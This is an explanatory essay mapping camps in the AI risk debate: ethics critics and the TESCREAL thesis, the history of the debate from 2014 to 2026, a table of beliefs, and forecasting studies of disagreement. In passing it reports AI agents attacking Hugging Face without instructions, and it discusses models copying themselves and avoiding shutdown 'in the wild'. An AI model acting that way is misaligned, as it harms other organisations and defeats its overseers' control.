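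Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, because she refused to take her name off it. Google has described her departure as a resignation, and Texas Public Radio says only that she left because of a dispute over the paper. In all of these accounts, the company objected to its own staff publishing criticism of a technology it was building, which fits the camp's view of corporate power.

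### Harm as a result of power

The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support, which displeased the paper's four authors. Margaret Mitchell, who had also worked on ethical AI at Google, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She is not Melanie Mitchell, who spoke in the Munk Debate.

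All four replied in a statement that DAIR (2023) published on March 31. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. The letter warned of "powerful digital minds" but, in their view, addressed none of the existing harms. The harms they named were worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

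The statement's central principle is that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Describing a program as a mind with its own intentions makes it easier to overlook the company that built it and the customer who chose to use it.

Critics who hold this account of harm propose different remedies from people who treat harm as a technical fault. Suppose a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. An engineer could collect better data until the system recognized everyone equally well. That would prevent some wrongful arrests, but it would also make the system better at tracking migrants at what DAIR calls "digital border walls". These critics care more about whether the border agency should have the system at all, and whether migrants have any say in that.

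Even measuring harm involves decisions about power. Bender and colleagues point out that men and women differ significantly in what they consider online sexual harassment. A company that builds a filter for it must choose whose definition to use.

The 2023 statement calls for laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products generate. It also calls for gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing output to help decide what gets built. The critics support regulation, but their position fits question 5 awkwardly. They think debating a slowdown already concedes too much, because AI development is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

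Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument about hype in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, addressed corporate power in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*.

The power-based account works best when an AI does roughly what its owner wants. It works less well for the pessimists' scenario, in which the company also loses control and nobody profits. The critics could still reasonably blame the company for choosing to build the system, but that wouldn't help anyone control the system afterwards.

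Oldenburg and Papyshev also criticize some writers in this tradition for describing AI's harms as so deeply embedded in society that regulating them looks futile. But they say the tradition favors regulation and has influenced the European Union's AI Act, so its members who campaign for laws presumably don't think regulation is useless.

### The TESCREAL thesis

If AGI is hype, it is odd that so many people want to build it. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered an explanation in a paper that the journal First Monday published in 2024. They trace the goal to seven linked ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

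- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as aging.
- Extropianism is an early version of transhumanism that stresses unlimited growth and self-improvement.
- Singularitarianism expects superintelligence to transform the world and wants people to help bring it about.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, wants human or artificial minds to spread through the universe.
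- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, which tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism tries to do the most good with the resources available.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also argue that eugenicists' attitudes, such as racism and ableism, remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. As a result, they say, these people build systems that hurt marginalized groups and centralize power, while the language of "safety" helps them avoid accountability.

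The historical claim has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. But an idea's origins don't determine how people later use it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which medical researchers use without practising eugenics.

The claim about the present therefore needs its own evidence about what people at AI companies believe and how those beliefs affect their products. Globaia's summary of the paper for general readers says that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views it describes, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. That makes the claim more plausible but harder to check by asking those people.

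Profit is a simpler explanation, and the 2023 statement itself blamed "the profit motive" for the race to build larger systems. But OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that wanted to build AGI, long before anyone knew how to make money from it, and Yudkowsky had set out to build smarter-than-human AI in 2000. Ideology probably explains why people started trying to build AGI better than it explains why investors now pay for it.

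Torres also argues that accelerationists and AI safety researchers are much the same sort of people, as *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports. On this view, even researchers who want to slow AI down will join the race once they think alignment is solved. The argument has some merit, since Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt to enhance human intelligence, which is a transhumanist project. But a shared hope for the distant future is a poor predictor of present politics. Yudkowsky wants an international ban, while Andreessen regards delay as a form of murder.

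The label has attracted a lot of criticism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether it tells us anything and objects that it treats quite different philosophies as one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, call the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls it "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address Lazar's objection about the missing strands.

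Häggström, a mathematician whose work is mainly on the safety side, accuses Gebru and Torres of deceptive quotation. Geoffrey Hinton had said that he considered being replaced by smarter machines a more serious threat than biased AI, but he added that bias was already doing harm and that people had to deal with it urgently. Gebru and Torres left out the second part, which makes him seem not to care about present harm.

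They advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because a developer can write safety tests for a translation program but not for a system meant to do everything. This advice doesn't depend on the history. Soares, whom they would presumably count as a TESCREAList, makes a similar exception for specialized AI in his proposed halt.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm assumes that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harm, and that the risk of extinction is too small to justify this. Meredith Whittaker, who calls the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", accepts the second assumption. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could accept the first and still welcome the shift in attention.

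The first premise is a factual claim that could be wrong. Häggström points out that two neighboring subjects may compete for a fixed amount of attention, but interest in one may also spread to the other. An alarming letter about extinction might lead an editor to assign more stories about AI, including some about biased hiring software.

The answer also depends on whether we measure the number of articles about present harm or their share of coverage. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on AI's dangers, 70 of them about present harm. After a letter about extinction, they publish 200, 90 of them about present harm. The share has fallen from 70% to 45%, but the number has risen by 20. Even that increase wouldn't show that the letter helped. If a popular new chatbot would have led to 110 articles about present harm without the letter, then the letter reduced the number by 20.

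Good evidence would compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. It should also look at resources that really are limited, such as grant money and the time legislators spend on bills. A foundation with a fixed budget can't fund more work on extinction risk without cutting something else.

Häggström describes two preliminary studies, both from 2023. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of the year after the two open letters on extreme risk that spring. But GPT-4's release at about the same time had increased interest in AI generally, so the letters may not have caused the rise. Friedrich largely avoided that problem by running an experiment. People who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with the problems AI ethicists study. However, they didn't have to choose between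 the two causes, as a legislator with time for only one bill might.

Neither study settles the question, as Häggström says, but both are evidence against the distraction argument. The people who make that argument now bear the burden of proof. Citation studies address the related question of whether the two research fields are separate communities.

The charge that extinction talk flatters AI companies is about motives, and the evidence is mixed. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and some people suspected that Amodei's September 2026 essay was marketing for a share sale. But the donors to Leading the Future, who paid for the campaign against Alex Bores, evidently thought fear of AI was bad for business.

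Häggström expected each side to accuse the other of diverting attention, but he found that calls for the other side to back off came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He also complains that its members rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for existential risk. That is fair of the 2023 statement, which calls powerful digital minds "imaginary" without saying why nobody could build one. He speculates that the critics' politics make it hard for them to take seriously a danger that would kill rich and poor alike. This is the same kind of argument he dislikes in Gebru and Torres, since it explains why people hold a belief without showing that the belief is false.

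The kinds of evidence each side relies on are probably a better explanation. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces AI ethics to the study of algorithms in use, which gained momentum once those algorithms were visibly hurting people. AI ethics researchers often interview the communities affected. Research on AI safety began with theories about future systems and relies more on technical tests. In the paper's survey of 93 researchers, those with technical specialties tended to value research on human subjects less. Ethics researchers who are used to starting with people who have been harmed will find it hard to believe in a danger that hasn't harmed anyone yet. The pessimists would answer that if we wait for superintelligence to harm someone, we will have waited too long.

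### How the critics differ from normal-technology skeptics

Narayanan and Kapoor share this camp's doubt that AI will escape human control and its worries about discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. Their camp and this one would usually give the same answers to questions 2 and 4, about AI's goals and the priority of present harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring large gains and want to help schools and hospitals use it well, while the ethics critics ask who would benefit. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most language technology serves people who already have the most privilege, such as those who can afford a smart speaker and speak a language variety it recognizes.

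They also disagree about who should adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think those gains come when people reorganize their work around a technology. The 2023 statement rejects this kind of adjustment and calls for "machines that work for us" rather than a society that adapts to whatever a few privileged people decide to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the ethics critics most sharply about companies. They count on market forces to do much to keep AI under control, whereas the critics see the profit motive as the main cause of harm. Both can be right about different products, because market pressure protects customers far better than it protects everybody else. A hospital will stop buying software that misreads its scans. But an employer may never notice that its hiring software rejects good applicants because of their race, and the applicants aren't the ones paying for it.

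### The incidents of 2026

In its September 2026 guide, Texas Public Radio still summarized the camp's position much as its members had in 2023, but added autonomous weapons to the usual list of concerns.

The incidents of that summer fit the power-based account well. The people who used Australia's Medicare system had no say in whether a company in San Francisco should run such tests. If responsibility lies with the builders, then OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist in 2023, and the phrase "rogue agents" understates the company's responsibility. LeCun also blamed OpenAI, though he draws very different conclusions about regulation.

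The incidents are harder to reconcile with the claim about hype. The attack on Hugging Face makes it much harder for the critics to treat a dangerous AI system acting without instructions as a fantasy, as they could in 2023. The attack was a present harm of roughly the kind that safety researchers had warned about, though it didn't take superintelligence and needn't have involved a mind. People who put present harms first therefore now have their own reason to study loss of control.

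## How the map of camps changed from 2014 to 2026

Few of the six camps existed in their present form in 2014. The public argument then was mostly between people who worried about superintelligence and people who thought it too remote to worry about. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the case for concern that year in his book *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended it and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, replied in 2015 that he worried about killer robots no more than about overpopulation on Mars. The two sides were partly arguing about different questions, because Bostrom gave no firm date, and starting early on a hard problem can make sense even if the problem is fifty years away.

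Sam Altman was one of the worriers. In February 2015 he praised Bostrom's book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he and Musk helped found OpenAI. A group of its staff left in 2021 to start Anthropic, which presented itself as the more careful company. The iterative deployers therefore began as a branch of the worried camp, which probably explains why some of them still give high estimates of the chance of disaster.

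### A second field grows up separately

Research on AI ethics grew in the same years, but the people doing it had little contact with Bostrom's readers. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict who would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Researchers in the field started their own conference on fairness and accountability that year.

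None of this work depended on when superintelligence would arrive. A court was already using the program, so Ng and Bostrom could both have accepted ProPublica's findings without changing their minds about anything they disagreed on. The two fields could mostly ignore each other until ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the letter calling for a six-month pause. Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Yudkowsky refused because he thought it understated the danger, and the ethics critics objected that it ignored existing harm. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis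 Hassabis signed the statement, though they hadn't signed the March letter.

The two lists show that three heads of leading AI companies were willing to say that AI might kill everyone, but not to stop training it for six months. After that, a person's view on extinction risk was no longer a reliable guide to their view on slowing development.

Geoffrey Hinton also signed the May statement, weeks after leaving Google so he could speak freely. Schneier on Security pointed out that he and Bengio had spent years arguing against critics who doubted computers could ever imitate the human mind, and were now warning that computers might do it too well.

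Hinton mainly changed his answer to question 1, on the arrival date. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. One reason was that many copies of a digital model can pool what each has learned, which brains can't do. He was already worried about AI before then. The New Yorker quoted him in 2015 as saying that political systems would use AI to terrorize people, and that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. At the time, he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070.

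Bengio also changed his timeline. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in August 2023 he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His later writing makes him harder to place on a map with safety at one end and ethics at the other. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he worries that humans will lose control of AI, that companies will use AGI to co-opt governments, and that governments will use it to oppress their people. He thinks a perfectly coordinated humanity wouldn't strictly need to solve alignment, because everyone could refrain from dangerous experiments.

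### OpenAI's board and California's bill

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Prospect presented the crisis as an apparent clash between doomers on the board and accelerationists, but Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Many of them were also about to sell shares whose value depended on the company surviving, so their threat doesn't show that they were accelerationists.

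So the crisis is weak evidence that two camps were fighting for control of OpenAI. It did show that a nonprofit board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive couldn't make the dismissal last when staff and investors opposed it. People who had counted on corporate structure to restrain AI companies had a new reason to want laws.

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of who would support an AI safety law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wanted to require developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The bill would have let the state sue them if their negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk backed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House.

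The bill also divided the iterative deployers. OpenAI opposed it and said it preferred federal rules. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 employees of AI companies, including some at OpenAI, signed a letter in support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models rather than risky uses. Wiener later got a narrower law passed, and in November 2026 he won a seat in Congress with help from Public First, according to NDTV Profit.

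### The populist right joins in

Until 2025 the best-known participants in this debate on the American right were the tech right, who wanted AI to develop faster. That changed when House Republicans voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Steve Bannon campaigned against the measure, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, led the effort to remove it. The Senate struck it out 99 to 1 in July 2025.

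In October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. This demanded far more than the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, because the prohibition might never end. The statement also attracted people who had taken little part in the earlier argument. The signatories included Bannon, Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

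Bannon's support for a ban doesn't mean he shares the views of AI safety researchers. A person can support a ban because a superintelligence might kill everyone, or because a few rich men in California shouldn't decide what happens to everyone's job. The statement's condition on safety fits the first reason, and its condition on public support fits the second.

### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

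In July 2026, senior people at the companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Wanting the option of a slowdown is weaker than wanting one, but this was the first of these documents to bring company leaders close to the demand they had declined to sign in 2023.

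Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger agreed that the risk was real and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

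Coxon's change of mind differed from Hinton's. Reporter.gr (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. When he left, he still thought its efforts were sincere, but he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI beyond human ability without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He had given up the iterative deployers' argument that careful developers should be among those in the lead. Amodei, who published his own call for a slower pace four days later, still accepts that argument.

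### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15 the Future of Life Institute held its "Pro-Human Assembly" in a Washington ballroom. In March the institute had published 33 principles for a "pro-human" movement, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies must answer for its effects. Nearly 300 people came to the assembly, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The speakers included religious leaders, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Curi (2026) had reported in *Scoop* the day before that Coxon would join them.

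Bernie Sanders complained that the public had "virtually no input into the AI revolution". He hoped Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon spoke directly after him and told the audience, "We're not doomers". He wanted to send all Chinese nationals in American laboratories home and end exchanges of chips and knowledge. It is hard to see how one government could follow both men's advice, because a treaty needs inspectors and some exchange of technical information, while Bannon wanted less contact of every kind.

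A spokesperson for Sanders said that he and Bannon were not coordinating and did not want to appear together, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026). Sanders still drew criticism from the left. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked him and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon and Amy Kremer, who had organized the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021.

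The speakers shared a distrust of the people who run AI companies. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* quotes a statement in which Bannon said that "oligarchs" had lied from the beginning about the dangers of acceleration. Such distrust can hold a coalition together while it tries to stop something, but it doesn't help the members write a law.

### The campaign against safety advocates

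The day before the assembly, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, supported guardrails but wanted companies to police their own safety, because he thought the US would lose the race with China under a moratorium.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine were old, and each spiked right after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future.

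Johnston sympathizes with the safety side. He used keyword searches to find accounts pushing these arguments, so his data can't show what share of all the criticism came from people connected to the industry. Many people independently reacting to the same news would also produce a simultaneous spike. But he shows that well-funded opponents of regulation amplified the attacks while accusing safety advocates of running a well-funded campaign. He acknowledges that the safety groups have plenty of money too, and that some of the busiest critics had no known link to the industry. A few of those critics were on the left and dismissed the fears as hype.

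The same accusation soon appeared in the conservative press. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, took the custom T-shirts at a small protest as a sign that somebody had staged the alarm. Other conservatives disagreed. In The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, a senior editor complained of a developing right-wing consensus against "AI doomerism" and sided with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, which he admitted put him at odds with the magazine's executive director. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had established as fact that agents go off-script, which had previously been speculation.

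### The midterms and the marches

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centers helped them in several important races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives the examples of Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who both used voters' unease about data centers to defeat sitting Republicans. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

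This is not a victory for any of the six camps, because a voter can oppose a data center that might raise electricity bills without having any view on whether an AI has goals of its own. Such voters may now be the most powerful group in American AI politics, and none of the typologies has a name for them. Some politicians are trying to connect these voters' complaint to larger fears about AI. Jon Ossoff, who won his Senate race in Georgia decisively, attacked tech titans in his victory speech who "build bunkers" while warning of human extinction.

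Far fewer people march specifically about superintelligence. About 150 gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on November 14 to demand a treaty before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Zougla.gr, 2026). The organizers had announced rallies in about 20 cities. In May, MIRI had proposed a draft agreement modeled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Hundreds also marched in London after the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, but more than 300 had marched there in February, before both the attack and Coxon's resignation. Pressure on legislators continued after Meta's chief warned around November 23 that superintelligence "is arriving". One congresswoman responded by asking how many more of the industry's own scientists would have to speak up before Congress regulated it (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt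 AI Race Grow* (2026)).

### Less typical changes of mind

Some people changed camps for reasons other than faster-than-expected AI progress. Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist, warned in 2002 that biotechnology might alter human nature. In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, he now discusses an existential threat from AI, which he says comes from our tendency to "delegate too much authority to machines". Someone could share this concern while doubting that an AI would ever seek power, since people might hand power over for convenience. Fukuyama's view is surprisingly close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who also think the important question is how much power people give to AI, but are more hopeful about the answer.

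In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Bate describes losing his optimism during Covid, when he came to think that institutions overreach under uncertainty and rarely admit mistakes. His view of technology hardly changed, but he now distrusts the regulators that most people worried about AI want to empower, so his skepticism is of little use to anyone campaigning for a pause.

People also move in the other direction. In *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*, published in The Fulcrum, a writer who once put reducing a small chance of catastrophe first now worries more about missing AI's benefits. Such a change in priorities need not involve a new estimate of the risk.

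People can also change labels while their beliefs stay the same. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator unrelated to the normal-technology view, who used to have "e/acc" in his profile but decided the movement wasn't for him. Narayanan still puts P(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero", but he expects recursive self-improvement within a year and gives a 5% chance that silicon will replace every human body by 2050. Most people would count at least some versions of that replacement as doom.

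### Which divisions lasted

The 2014 argument continues. In October 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that developers can keep increasing, and that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his own argument needs no philosophical claim beyond that trend continuing past human level. Ng's argument that the danger is far off has become harder to make, but faster progress alone won't settle Pinker's objection, because it doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives.

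The split between people who put present harm first and people who put extinction first has also lasted, at least among researchers. Politicians and campaigners cross it more easily. At the Pro-Human Assembly, parents who had lost children to present harms stood beside people who feared extinction. The division among worried people over whether to build advanced AI has probably sharpened since 2015, because the companies building it are now enormous and some of their staff have joined the opponents.

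The alliances have been much less stable. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on SB 1047 but agreed about pacing AI development two years later. Musk signed the pause letter, backed SB 1047 and endorsed Amodei's call, but in 2026 he spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas while Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Sanders and Bannon both want to slow AI down but would disagree about any provision on China.

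## The beliefs that separate the camps

The table gives each camp's usual answer to the five questions. "Split" means prominent members disagree or won't give a plain yes or no.

| Camp | 1. Superintelligence within about two decades? | 2. Goals its developers did not choose? | 3. Can trial and error fix its failures? | 4. Present harms first? | 5. Should the law slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
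| High-doom pessimists | Usually yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Moderate alignment researchers | Split | Split | Mostly yes | No | Split |
| Iterative deployers | Yes | Split | Yes | No | Split |
| Normal-technology skeptics | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accelerationists | Mostly yes | Split | Mostly yes | No | Split (Buterin would accept a temporary cut) |
| AI ethics critics | No | No | Split | Yes | Split |

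Several of these entries are debatable. The ethics critics want far more regulation but reject the idea that speed is the issue, and their first question about trial and error would be who suffers from the errors.

If the qualifiers "mostly" and "usually" are ignored, the six camps cover 13 of the 32 possible combinations of answers, so about 41% of people who answered at random would fit at least one camp. The camps also overlap, since every combination that fits an iterative deployer or an accelerationist also fits a moderate, and the skeptics' only combination also fits an ethics critic. The five questions therefore separate only three groups: the pessimists, a large middle, and the people who put present harms first. More specific questions are needed to separate all six camps.

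### What divides each pair

Pessimists and moderates disagree about how much of what developers learn by trial and error on weak systems will still hold for one that could overpower them.

Moderates and iterative deployers mostly agree about trial and error, but they disagree about whether a careful company lowers the risk by building the most advanced systems itself. Jacob Coxon changed his mind about this before he left Anthropic. Iterative deployers disagree with most accelerationists about whether a company should ever hold back a model that works. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Andreessen would object that delay causes deaths.

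Between the moderates and the normal-technology skeptics, the main question is how fast AI's effects spread. The fullest list of their differences comes from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, whose members are at the more worried end of the debate. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.
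- Strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
- People can manage the risk by controlling AI, without aligning it.
- "Speculative" risks form a separate category that deserves less priority.
- Nobody needs to prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough.

The two claims about speed matter most because, if they are true, being wrong about the others is less dangerous. A society with decades to adapt can be wrong about control for a while and still recover.

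Skeptics and ethics critics disagree about whether market pressure makes AI safer. Ethics critics also disagree with people who warn of extinction, partly about how much evidence a warning needs. A *Nature* editorial dismissed such warnings as fearmongering that distracted from the real issues. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how experts assess risk in public, replies that the people raising the alarm include leading scientists such as Stuart Russell, and that the bar for taking a danger like this seriously should be low, though it doesn't claim that they are right. An ethics critic could answer that a very low bar would require people to spend time on a great many frightening stories.

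### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid 22 people to argue about AI risk for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven participants were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, meaning people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other knowledgeable people, recommended mainly by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study.

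Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI. Each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the groups. The gap also isn't due to the strict definition of catastrophe, because when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% for the skeptics and 32% for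 the concerned group.

The participants' main job was to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. A good crux could realistically turn out either way, and the result would change people's estimates of the risk. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show a certain dangerous ability by 2030, and she would move to 28% if it did and to about 16% if it didn't. By FRI's measure, that is a relatively good crux.

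The best crux for bringing the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". For a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, it would work like this:

- If the answer is yes, the concerned participant rises to 30.5% and the skeptic to only 0.22%, so the gap grows to about 30 percentage points.
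- If the answer is no, the concerned participant falls to 19.4% and the skeptic hardly moves, so the gap shrinks to about 19 points.

The gap shrinks by about 5% when each answer is weighted by how likely the pair thought it was. So the best crux found narrows the disagreement mainly if nothing alarming happens.

This is partly arithmetic, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. If one question could have settled most of the dispute, the two sides would probably have been closer already.

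The median participant on either side wouldn't have changed their estimate if American growth averaged 4% a year, if AI became a partisan issue or if the government required testing before release, though all three are popular topics. A theoretical solution to alignment that careful people accepted would have lowered the concerned group's median estimate to 2% but left the skeptics' unchanged.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would have paid most attention to other superforecasters, and the concerned group to five named alignment researchers. If those researchers became less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median skeptic's view wouldn't change. When somebody whose judgment you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something, and Rosenberg and colleagues think this is a likelier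 explanation than loyalty to a camp.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw 40%. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly capable AI becomes powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor also debate with their critics.

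The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned side has to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but said it doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable. The second reader is right, though the rule that the world usually changes slowly is a weak guide to a technology with no close precedent.

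FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. It also had no group of ethics critics or accelerationists, and its "skeptics" were people who gave low estimates of AI risk, whatever their reasons.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of disagreement without recruiting participants. They used language models to analyze 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, pick out 1,943 conclusions about AI and list the premises behind each. They sorted the premises into five kinds: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

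In the paper, "x-risk" has its usual meaning of existential risk, and "e-risk" means risk to employment. "S-risk" means risk to human social relationships, for example from AI companions, although elsewhere in this field it usually means a risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy appeared on the podcast separately, and both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their disagreement to three questions:

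- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- Can a large number of good AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (cause and effect)
- Does the history of people finding countermeasures to new technology apply to a danger that allows no second chance? (fact)

Four other disagreements between the two men follow from the first. All three questions are versions of question 3, on trial and error. This is good evidence that question 3 divides people at opposite ends of the debate, not just pessimists from moderates.

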